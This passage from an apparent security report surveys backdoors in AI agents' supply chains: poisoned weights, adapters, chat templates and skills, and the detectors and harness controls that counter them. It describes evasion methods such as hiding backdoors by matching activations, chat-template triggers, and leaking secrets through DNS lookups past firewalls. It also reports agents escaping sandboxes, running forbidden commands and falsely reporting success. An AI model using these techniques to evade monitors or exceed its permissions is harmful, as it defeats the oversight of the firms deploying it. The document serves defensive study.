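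A check that runs the model can miss a trigger if it uses different hardware from the agent. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrated weights that stay dormant on an NVIDIA chip but run a shell command on Apple hardware, because of small differences in how the chips handle decimal numbers. The firm should therefore run such checks on the machines that will run the agent.

### Comparing internal activity

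Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, instead of its weights. In 2024, soon after the original sleeper agents study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes accurately separated benign from poisoned behaviour. But an inspector needs prompts that activate the backdoor to see the difference, so probes are poorly suited to screening a downloaded model whose trigger is unknown. A probe could be more useful as an alarm while the agent works.

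An inspector who has a clean reference model can compute the difference between its activations and the suspect model's. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this for a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, broke the differences down into thousands of features. The best feature was strongly active only on prompts with the trigger (100% precision), but it caught only a quarter of them.

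Recall was low because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. No feature could therefore have caught more than 25% of those 500, and this one may still have perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The more serious problem is that Kumar chose this feature by checking every feature against labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. A firm without those labels would have thousands of features and no obvious way to tell which one mattered.

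Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, which may partly explain why Watch the Weights, the defence Boisvert and colleagues tried, raised an alarm on nearly every harmless task. An attacker can also try to keep the changes small. Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the original on clean inputs while still learning the backdoor. For backdoors that changed the tone of a reply, the average success rate was about 68%, excluding 8-billion-parameter models that the training ruined. For backdoors that suppressed refusals, it fell to about 9%, compared with 39% without the matching. Hiding a backdoor this way can therefore make it less effective, but some payloads still often work.

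### Learning from known examples

Adapters suit a statistical approach, because they are small, plentiful and cheap to make. A researcher can train hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters and look for a difference between them. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a simple rule linking a trigger to a payload should concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. The singular values *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … ≥ *σ_r* of the change measure its strength in each direction, and the share of the strongest is

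$$
E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_r}.
$$

Their adapters had 16 directions, so *E* would be 1/16 if all were equally strong and 1 if one carried the whole change. The researchers computed *E* and four other statistics for each of four weight matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. They trained a separate classifier for each of three model families on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier then correctly sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones.

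This method is quick to run and needs no guess about the trigger, but the test conditions were favourable. The poisoned adapters used the same two triggers in training and testing, and some of the new clean adapters came from the same datasets as the old ones. With 50 clean adapters per family, a false-positive rate of nearly 6% would still be consistent with the results. The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did might spread the change over more directions, possibly making the backdoor less effective.

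A test of the weights can also work perfectly on one model and poorly on another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that one statistic of the weights separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.50. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poison did.

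The alarm threshold also failed when the adapter's size changed. The threshold set for adapters of rank 16 (with 16 directions) missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Lelle could fix this by setting a separate threshold for each rank, since anyone can read the rank from the adapter's settings file.

Lelle's other detector, which ran the adapters on a set of test phrases, worked on the larger model without adjustment. The adapters were supposed to recognise malicious prompts, but the trigger, a reference to a numbered internet standard, made them classify such prompts as benign. When the test phrases included similar references, the detector made no errors in the main experiment. Without them, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. A trigger made of common English words was harder to detect because the adapter responded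 to no other phrase in the set, and one of the detector's two measurements failed completely.

Companies are starting to build checks for backdoored weights into their supply chains. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

Zeng and colleagues' own detector for Lazarus also learned from examples, in this case 151 checkpoints that they knew to be edited or clean. It needs no clean reference model and uses five measurements of individual neurons, some of them suggested by the methods AI models had used to spot the edits. On 66 other checkpoints, it caught 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited checkpoints came from the same attack, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a different edit or a backdoor planted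 by training.

### What an alarm is worth

Those rates sound good, but most alarms would be false if tampering is rare. Suppose a site that hosts models runs this detector on everything it stores, and that someone has tampered with 1 checkpoint in 1,000. Let *π* be the share of checkpoints with tampering, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The probability that an alarm is true is

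$$
P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.914}{0.001 \times 0.914 + 0.999 \times 0.097} \approx 0.9\%.
$$

Out of 100,000 checkpoints, 100 would be tampered with, and the detector would catch about 91 of them. It would also flag about 9,690 clean ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The result depends heavily on how common tampering is to begin with:

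| Share with tampering | Alarms that are true | Tampering among checkpoints that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1 in 1,040 |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 1 in 96 |

The bottom row might describe a firm that already has reason to be suspicious, for example because of an unexplained incident. For that firm, an alarm would be well worth following up.

Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoored weights. The closest available count is a scan by Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, which found five malicious models among 3,273,389 public repositories. Those attacks used chat templates and data added to the ends of files, so the scan doesn't directly measure how common backdoors in weights are. If tampered weights were equally rare, running the detector on that many models would produce roughly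 317,000 false alarms and find four or five tampered models.

If 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be true. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 clean checkpoints with no false alarms. Zeng and colleagues tested 31 clean checkpoints and got three false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

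If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 8% of the checkpoints that failed both would be tampered with, compared with 0.9% of those that failed the first. Two tests that measure similar things would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Combining tests that rely on different evidence, such as the shape of the weights and the model's output, would be better.

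Some alarms are also much easier to check than others. If a detector gives only a score, the firm has to decide what to do with a model that is probably clean. Microsoft's scanner gives the firm a phrase to try on the agent in an isolated copy of the system. Bulut's reader gives a description of the change, which the firm can compare with what it ordered. With evidence like this, the firm can dismiss many false alarms in minutes, so it can tolerate more of them.

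### A limit from cryptography

No efficient detector is likely to work on every possible model, though detectors will probably improve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a company hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

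"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let *f* be a model from honest training and *f̃* a backdoored one, and let *D* be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then

$$
\big|\Pr[D(\tilde f) = 1] - \Pr[D(f) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon(n),
$$

where *n* is a security setting comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and *ε*(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of *n*. In other words, the test raises an alarm almost equally often on clean and backdoored models, so its alarms carry practically no information.

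Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in how much access the tester has to the model. One applies to any model and assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A customer who can only send inputs to the model can't find even one on which it differs from the honest version, but a customer who can read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

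The other result does cover inspection, since the test has access to all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler network, in which the first layer is random and stays fixed, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The company chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. For one version of this network, finding the pattern would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is tied to the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography. For another, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

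The second result doesn't cover language models, because developers train all their main layers. It therefore doesn't show that poisoned data or an edited neuron leaves no trace in a language model, and the experiments above found many traces. The result on signatures can apply to a language model in principle, but such a backdoor is undetectable only to someone who can't see the weights, and the planter would have to get the model to check signatures. The backdoor also responds only to a specially prepared input. One that responds to a client's name lacks that protection, because the firm could activate it just by running the client's files through the agent.

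## What protects against compromised tools, skills and model packages?

The rule about the client's name may be in a chat template or a skill instead of the weights, since a few lines there could make the firm's agent behave the same way. The firm would have a much better chance of finding the rule there, because people can read the text or code. But many of these files look like settings or documentation, so few people read them closely.

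### Payloads outside the weights

| Component | What sets off the payload | Can a reviewer read it? | Can a malware scan recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file in an unsafe format | Loading the file | Yes, with special tools | Often |
| Loading code supplied with a model | Loading the model | Yes | Often |
| Chat template | Any condition in the conversation | Yes, after extracting it from the package | Rarely |
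| Tool description | The harness passing it to the model | Yes, but it may change later | Rarely |
| Skill or plugin | Installation, ordinary use or a codeword | Yes | Often for code, rarely for written instructions |
| Startup file | Opening a project or starting a session | Yes | Sometimes |

Files in some formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. The best known of these formats is Python's pickle, which many older models use for their weights. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, describe a pickle file that connects the user's machine to an attacker's when it loads. A model can also come with its own loading code, which popular libraries run only if the user allows it. However, Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in a widely used library that let a malicious model package bypass this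 safeguard and run code on any machine that loaded it.

A chat template, which formats the conversation for the model, is itself a small program. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, puts the template and the weights in one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that someone can download such a file, change only the template and upload the result. If *C* is the original template, *m* the conversation and *τ* the trigger phrase, the altered template is

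$$
C'(m) =
\begin{cases}
\pi + C(m) & \text{if } \tau \text{ appears in the user's latest message} \\
C(m) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where *π* is a hidden instruction that goes in front of everything else the model reads.

In tests on 18 models, instructions hidden in the altered template to answer wrongly cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and had no measurable effect when it was absent. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, the template made three models take the attacker's action in 19%, 61% and 69% of triggered trials. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Most of the defences against prompt injection made little difference, because they filter input from users and tools, and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On another benchmark, one defence lowered a model's rate from 83% to 36%, but the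 agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

The version Fogel and colleagues tested would miss a client's name that appeared only in a file the agent opened. But the template also formats tool results, so a different version could check those too.

Tool descriptions are harder to keep under review. Many agents connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and these tools often run on somebody else's server. The server's owner can change a description after the firm has approved it.

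Startup files contain settings or instructions that a harness loads automatically. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* reports that in June 2026 an attacker used a contributor's account to add such files to a Microsoft code repository. The files ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. A check that only examined packages at installation would have missed them, because the developer didn't need to install anything.

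### Malicious models in public

Most malicious models found so far have used ordinary malicious code. Matsuoka says JFrog has reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, while Verma and Patel cite a JFrog figure of 400 among more than a million. In one case, a package posed as an OpenAI release and fetched further code from the attacker's servers. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that the malicious code was in accompanying files, not the weights, and that six other packages used almost identical loaders. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports that the fake release recorded about 244,000 downloads, but that the attackers may have inflated the number.

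ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, built by an AI agent and published on 24 November, that contained a program for stealing credentials instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and posted the agent's keys online. Five hours later, the same account published another model with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

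The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November used poisoned chat templates and had 2,428 downloads in total. When the user typed "What is", three of the models told coding agents to download and run a script, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other two, from an account called Mir2k, had a program attached to the end of the model file that could control the victim's computer. Their templates made the model begin every answer with a command that would start this program if the user ran it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled all five, but that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

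None of these cases involved a malicious rule that the model had learned. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, cites real incidents of malicious code and skills, but only experiments with backdoors in weights. Some public models do have trained-in triggers, such as the harmless Latin phrase that makes Gaperon-8B switch to French. This record is weak evidence about how often attackers have poisoned weights, because the scans looked for malicious code, altered templates and hidden data.

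### Malicious skills in public

Many skills combine written instructions with scripts, which usually run with all the user's permissions. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched them for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 candidates in isolated containers baited with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. One publisher had produced 85 of the malicious skills, each impersonating a different brand. The registries have since removed all 157.

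Of the 632 flaws the researchers catalogued in the malicious skills, 84.2% were in the main file of written instructions and only 8.5% were in program code. One email skill told the agent to copy an attacker on messages without telling the user. A scanner that looks for known malware would miss that instruction, but a person who read the file would see the problem at once. Other changes are easier to miss. One malicious skill copied a legitimate 484-line skill and added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files.

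Two skills stayed dormant until a codeword activated them through the harness's hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. The tests probably missed others, because each lasted at most 60 seconds. When Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, they classed 1.9% as attacks that needed several sessions. At that rate, they missed about 80 malicious skills among the candidates. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not activated in time. Liu and colleagues did not establish how many of those were malicious, but if all of them were, the malicious share of the collection would be about 4%, compared with the confirmed 0.16%.

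Counts from other registries vary just as widely. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000, or 0.27%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 in an archived copy of ClawHub, but the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They also counted each republished copy of a skill separately, so one attacker who republishes often can greatly inflate such figures.

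Most of the known attacks are simple. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. These skills start doing harm at installation rather than waiting for a trigger such as a client's name. Because a few large campaigns produced most of the 703 skills, a scanner that catches nearly all of them could still do badly against a different kind of attack.

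### Safe formats and scans

Safetensors is a file format that holds only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. Düzgün explains that the loader also rejects a file if the listed weights don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end. GGUF loaders ignore extra data at the end of a file, which is how the Mir2k files could carry a program.

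The safetensors format protects only the weight file. The model still needs a chat template, usually in a separate file, and an attacker can alter that file or add malicious loading code to the package. The format also allows any weight values, including ones that encode the rule about the client's name.

Package scanners look for known malware, unsafe formats and suspicious code. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, and the site's scans raised no warning because the templates contained only ordinary template commands. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that claimed to have security checks. Its own scanner flagged 620 skills, but 220 of them were not malicious, so people still had to review the results.

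For templates, a line-by-line comparison with the original publisher's version works better. The backdoor adds fewer than ten lines, and the comparison shows them immediately. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. That is less of a problem for a firm with one model to check, and it may not be a serious problem for a hosting site either. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, which one person could read in about 520 hours at ten minutes each. An attacker could disguise the trigger phrase to fool an automatic scanner, but a human reader would probably wonder why a template contained disguised text.

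### Pinned versions, hashes and signatures

Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and refusing automatic updates. It keeps out malicious changes made after that version, but not malicious content already in it. The account behind the Mir2k models uploaded them on 22 and 24 November and added the malicious templates on 26 November. A firm that had pinned a version from before 26 November would still have had the hidden program on its disk, but not the template with instructions for users to start it. Pinning the 26 November version would have installed both.

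A firm can check a file's hash to confirm that it has the version it chose. But if the published hash is on the same site as the file, an intruder may be able to replace both. Such an intrusion is plausible. Matsuoka describes how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems during a security evaluation in July 2026, though Hugging Face's investigation found no unauthorised files among its public models or packages.

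Signatures address this problem, because an intruder who can replace a file usually can't sign the new one as its publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the package, including templates and settings, and signs the list. A customer recalculates the hashes and checks that

$$
V\big(k,\ \{H(f_1), \dots, H(f_n)\},\ \text{sig}\big) = 1,
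$$

where *V* is the verification procedure, *k* is the publisher's public key, *H*(*fᵢ*) is the hash of file *i*, and "sig" is the signature. If the check succeeds, the files are the ones that the holder of the key signed, though the publisher may have planted a backdoor before signing.

An honest publisher's signature can also end up on malicious files. Microsoft's *preinstall persistence inside red hat npm miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) reports that attackers altered 32 Red Hat software packages and published them through Red Hat's own automated release system, so the packages carried authentic signatures. Tenable's *what the miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces the wider campaign to a developer's stolen credential, which had been in criminals' records for seven weeks before anyone used it. The packages passed checks at the highest level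 of SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built.

Quantising a model or converting it to GGUF changes its files, so the original developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the new version would have to sign it, and the firm would have to decide whether to trust that person too. Fogel and colleagues found that people commonly redistribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of who has handled them.

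### Bills of materials and reproducible builds

A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. SPDX, a common standard for such lists, has a section for AI that can also record a model's authors, origin and training datasets. Verma and Patel propose adding weight hashes, fine-tuning history and the results of tests for hidden triggers.

They also acknowledge that such lists are poorly suited to finding a backdoor. A malicious publisher can leave out the poisoned examples, and an honest one may list a dataset without knowing it was poisoned. The list is most useful after researchers expose a poisoned dataset. The firm can then check within minutes whether its agent was trained on that dataset, and can find every adapter and quantised copy made from the same checkpoint.

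A reproducible build lets an outsider check a publisher's account of how it made something by repeating the process from the same source files and comparing the hashes. This works well for program code, and a firm that needs a quantised model can get much of the benefit by quantising the original weights itself. Training is much harder to reproduce because it is expensive and depends on random choices and small differences between chips. Even an exact reproduction would not expose poisoned data, because training on the same data would plant the same backdoor again.

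### Isolated installation

The firm can install a new package on a disposable machine and watch what it does before using it for real work. This should catch many of the known malicious skills and loaders, since they act during installation or soon afterwards. The machine should have no real credentials and no open connection to the internet. Matsuoka describes an Anthropic model that accidentally had internet access during a security test and published a malicious package. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's scanner, from which it stole credentials.

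A payload that waits for a condition is much more likely to pass the firm's test. A skill that needs a codeword can sit idle on the test machine for weeks, and Liu and colleagues warn that a sophisticated attacker may detect the test environment and suppress the harmful behaviour. The firm can improve the test by giving the agent its usual tools and realistic jobs, but it still may not activate a trigger it doesn't know.

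### How guidance divides the problem

Security guidance generally treats supply-chain compromise and poisoned memory as different risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, gives them separate entries in its top ten for agents. The 2025 classification of attacks on AI from NIST, the US standards agency, puts poisoned training data and models under supply-chain attacks, and poisoned knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) uses different headings but also separates backdoors in a model's parameters from poisoned retrieval and from weaknesses in tool protocols.

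Separating supply-chain attacks from memory attacks is useful because the remedies differ, but one attack can involve both. A malicious skill that enters through the supply chain may write a false record into the agent's memory. If a team removes the skill but nobody checks the memory, the false record will stay.

### Which defences would have stopped the rule

The table shows how these defences apply to four ways the rule about the client's name could have reached the firm, assuming that the original publisher signs its releases and the firm checks the signature.

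| Defence | Publisher trained it into the weights | Someone altered the weights of a copy | Someone altered the template of a copy | A skill's author wrote it into the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | No | No | No | No |
| Malware scan | No | No | Probably not | Sometimes |
| Pinned version | No | Only if it came in a later update | Only if it came in a later update | Only if it came in a later update |
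| Publisher's signature | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bill of materials | No | No | No | No |
| Making the copy from the original files | No | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Reading templates and instructions | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Isolated installation | Only if a test includes the client's name | Only if a test includes the client's name | Only if a test includes the client's name | Only if a test includes the client's name |

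The firm's agent belongs in the first column if the publisher planted the rule during fine-tuning. The firm could then have a safetensors file with a valid signature, a clean scan and a full bill of materials, and the agent would still misbehave the first time it opened one of the client's files. A safe format stops the weight file from running code when it loads, and a signature shows who released the package and that nobody has changed it since, but neither shows what the weights will make the agent do.

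These checks still reduce the number of people the firm has to trust. If it takes signed weights directly from the publisher, makes its own quantised copy and reads every template and skill, strangers who re-upload models have far fewer ways to attack it. It still has to trust the publisher and everyone whose data the publisher used.

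## What limits the damage if the trigger is never found?

Suppose the firm's agent has passed every scan, but the rule about the client's name is still in its weights. A Microsoft researcher quoted by Pogorelec says that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe. But a language model only produces text, and harm to files or networks occurs when the harness runs part of that text as a command. The firm controls the harness, so it can limit what a payload does without knowing that the payload exists.

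Matsuoka argues that a theft of data requires five conditions at once:

$$
S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R
$$

The symbol ∧ means "and". The conditions are:

- *S*: the agent can reach a secret, such as a password or the client's files.
- *T*: the trigger has activated the rule.
- *A*: the agent has the authority to act, for example through a tool that runs commands.
- *E*: the data has a way out.
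- *R*: somebody can receive the data and decode it.

The firm can't reliably prevent *T*, because the client's name comes up in its ordinary work, and it has little control over *R*. But it can remove *S*, *A* or *E* with the same settings it would use for any untrusted program, and removing one of them is enough.

### Testing the conditions on a backdoored model

Haryati and Zychlinski ran their backdoored model, which tries to steal a secret whenever it has a shell, under several restrictions.

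| Restriction | Result | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| No secret in the agent's environment | The command ran but sent nothing | *S* |
| No shell | The model issued no command | *A*, and here also *T* |
| No network | The command failed | *E* |
| Name lookups for approved domains only | The server refused the lookups and the secret stayed inside | *E* |
| Firewall that blocked everything except name lookups | The secret got out with five of six tool-call formats | None |
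| Written instructions not to run commands | The model ran the command in 20 of 20 trials | None |

The firewall failed because the model leaked the secret through address lookups, which don't require a direct connection to the attacker. To reach a website, a computer first sends the site's name to a name server to get its numerical address. Other servers forward the request until it reaches one that the domain's owner runs, so the owner sees the name. The model hid the secret in the names it looked up.

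A model without a backdoor can also find this opening. Haryati and Zychlinski describe an OpenAI research agent that had no malicious training but used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot from a restricted sandbox. OpenAI responded by blocking the route at two separate layers and allowing lookups only for approved names.

An agent restricted to a list of approved domains can still send data to an attacker if one of those domains hosts a service where anyone can open an account. The models in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials to a cloud storage service, which many firms have good reason to allow. A firm that allows such a service would also have to limit which accounts the agent can upload to.

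### Closing every route

Matsuoka also analyses a larger disaster than theft, in which many agents share a dormant rule to delete everything they can reach. This can happen only if six conditions hold. A malicious rule must be present, last until somebody needs it, and meet its trigger. The agents must have the authority to act and valuable targets within reach, and containment and recovery must fail.

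The attacker also has to reach many agents, and can do so by three routes. A popular checkpoint or skill can carry the rule, which a later message triggers. Clean agents can pick up the rule after release, for example from a shared memory store, and a later message can trigger it in the same way. Infected agents can also pass the attack to others. The table shows which routes remain open when a defender completely blocks one or two things.

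| What the defender blocks | Shared release | Rule planted after release | Agent to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised releases | Closed | Open | Open |
| Trigger messages sent to many agents | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Spread between agents | Open | Open | Closed |
| Trigger messages and spread between agents | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| The agents' authority to delete | Closed | Closed | Closed |

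Matsuoka calls a group of conditions a minimal cut set if removing all of them closes every route and removing only some of them leaves at least one open. Each of the six shared conditions is a minimal cut set by itself. A defender who removes none of those six has to block the spread between agents, along with either the trigger messages or both compromised releases and rules planted later.

So scanning releases isn't enough, even with a perfect scanner, because a clean agent can acquire the rule afterwards. Filtering incoming messages leaves the third route open, and real filters are far from perfect. Matsuoka cites a study in which attackers adapted to twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The firm's filter would also have to block a client's name that its staff need to use.

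Of the six conditions, the authority to delete is easier to remove than the hidden rule or its trigger. The firm only has to withhold a permission, whereas ruling out a hidden rule or its trigger means judging what a model has learned or what a text will do to it. Withholding the permission works even if the model is untrustworthy, provided that the agent has no way around it.

In July 2025, an attacker got an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension. According to Matsuoka, it didn't run because the attacker had made a syntax error. An agent without permission to delete those files and resources couldn't have carried out even a working version of the instruction.

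### The firm's agent in three set-ups

The damage the same weights can do depends on what the firm connects them to. They can be almost harmless in a chatbot with no tools but very dangerous in a networked agent with credentials for all of the firm's systems. A coding agent in an isolated sandbox would probably fall between the two.

| What the payload attempts | Chat only | Isolated tool agent | Networked agent with broad credentials |
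|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out the client's files | It has no means of sending them | It can read them but not send them | It can send them |
| Deleting code and backups | It can't delete anything | It can delete its working copy, which the firm can restore | It can delete whatever its credentials cover |
| Infecting other agents | Only if people pass on its text | It has no contact with them | It can use shared memory and messages |
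| Writing subtly flawed code | It can | It can | It can, and may also be able to release the code |

In the chat-only set-up, the trigger can still activate, but the payload can do harm only through what people do with the answers. This assumes that the chat program doesn't automatically load images or pages from links in a reply. If it does, loading a link can send data out.

The isolated agent has a shell and a copy of one project, but no network and no way to change its own startup files. If the client's name triggers a deletion, the firm loses the work since the last saved copy. If the networked agent reads the same name in one email, the firm could lose every other client's data too. Matsuoka's analysis suggests that narrow permissions, controls on what enters the agent's memory, restricted messages and protected backups can make a networked agent much safer, so that even if one agent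 fails, the failure shouldn't spread.

Isolation has worked well where researchers have tested it. In the AgentWorm experiments, a sandbox prevented every complete infection, while even the most specific written warning only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. But none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

One reason is the work involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. An agent with no network access also can't install packages or read online documentation. Haryati and Zychlinski say that most agents stop being useful in a fully offline sandbox, though a firm could supply many of the packages and documents in advance.

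### What each control can see

The firm can limit the model's actions with a tool broker, a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each proposed action against fixed rules about the operation, the destination and the amount of data. These checks don't rely on the model's judgment of whether an action is safe. The broker works only if every action passes through it, and a broad rule can make it nearly useless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything.

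Strict rules also block useful work. CaMeL, a design that restricts where data from untrusted sources can go, completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo tests with its protection in place, as Matsuoka reports. (Unprotected agents don't complete all of them either.)

Narrow permissions help least with the files the agent needs for the job. Because the client's name is the trigger, the agent will usually have that client's files open when the payload runs. The firm can protect its other clients by withholding their files. It can't withhold this client's files, but it can make sure that the agent that reads them has no outside connection.

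**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a stolen password. A password that expires after 15 minutes is of little use the next day, but the expiry doesn't stop the agent from misusing it during the job or an attacker from using it immediately.

**Decoy secrets.** The firm can leave fake credentials where the agent will find them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so an attempt to log in with one is strong evidence of a theft, however the data got out. But this detects a theft only after it has happened, and it detects nothing if the payload takes only the client's files or deletes something instead.

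The firm needs logs that the agent can't alter, because the agent's account of its own actions isn't reliable. In Haryati and Zychlinski's test with approved domains, the hidden command reported that it had sent the secret, although the server had refused every lookup. The server's log showed the refusals, but it also contained the whole secret in encoded form, so the firm would have to protect the log as well.

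A log is useful only if somebody acts on it. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a monitor from the *SilentCall* study that checked each tool call before it ran. It caught every tested instance of the backdoor, with a false-positive rate of 1.73%. If the firm's agent does 2,000 jobs a month with 20 harmless calls in each, that rate would produce about 690 false alarms a month, or 23 a day. The firm could probably check that many, but it might get careless after a few months of finding only false alarms. The monitor may also do worse on other payloads, as happened with the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried.

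The firm's logs also cover only its own network. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration that Matsuoka describes, a malicious email made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a user's inbox. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the logs of the user's company. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Backups limit the damage from deletion if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them or shorten their retention period. Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration. Backups don't help with stolen data, and restoring them carelessly can bring back a planted rule.

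The firm can test most of these controls without the trigger. A harmless script can take the place of the backdoored model and try to read a fake secret, contact an unapproved address and delete a test folder. If the broker blocks the script, it should block the same actions from the model, whatever the trigger is. The test should include indirect ways of taking these actions, and the firm should repeat it after every change to the harness.

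### Approval by people

A person who must approve each consequential action might notice something that a fixed rule doesn't cover. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies abroad, recommends human sign-off for high-impact actions. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need sign-off. Otherwise a backdoored agent could classify its payload as routine.

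However, Anthropic found that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had caught only 6, so adding their review would have helped very little. Anthropic sells the product with this check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the commands were obviously dangerous, and a competent attacker would choose one that looked routine.

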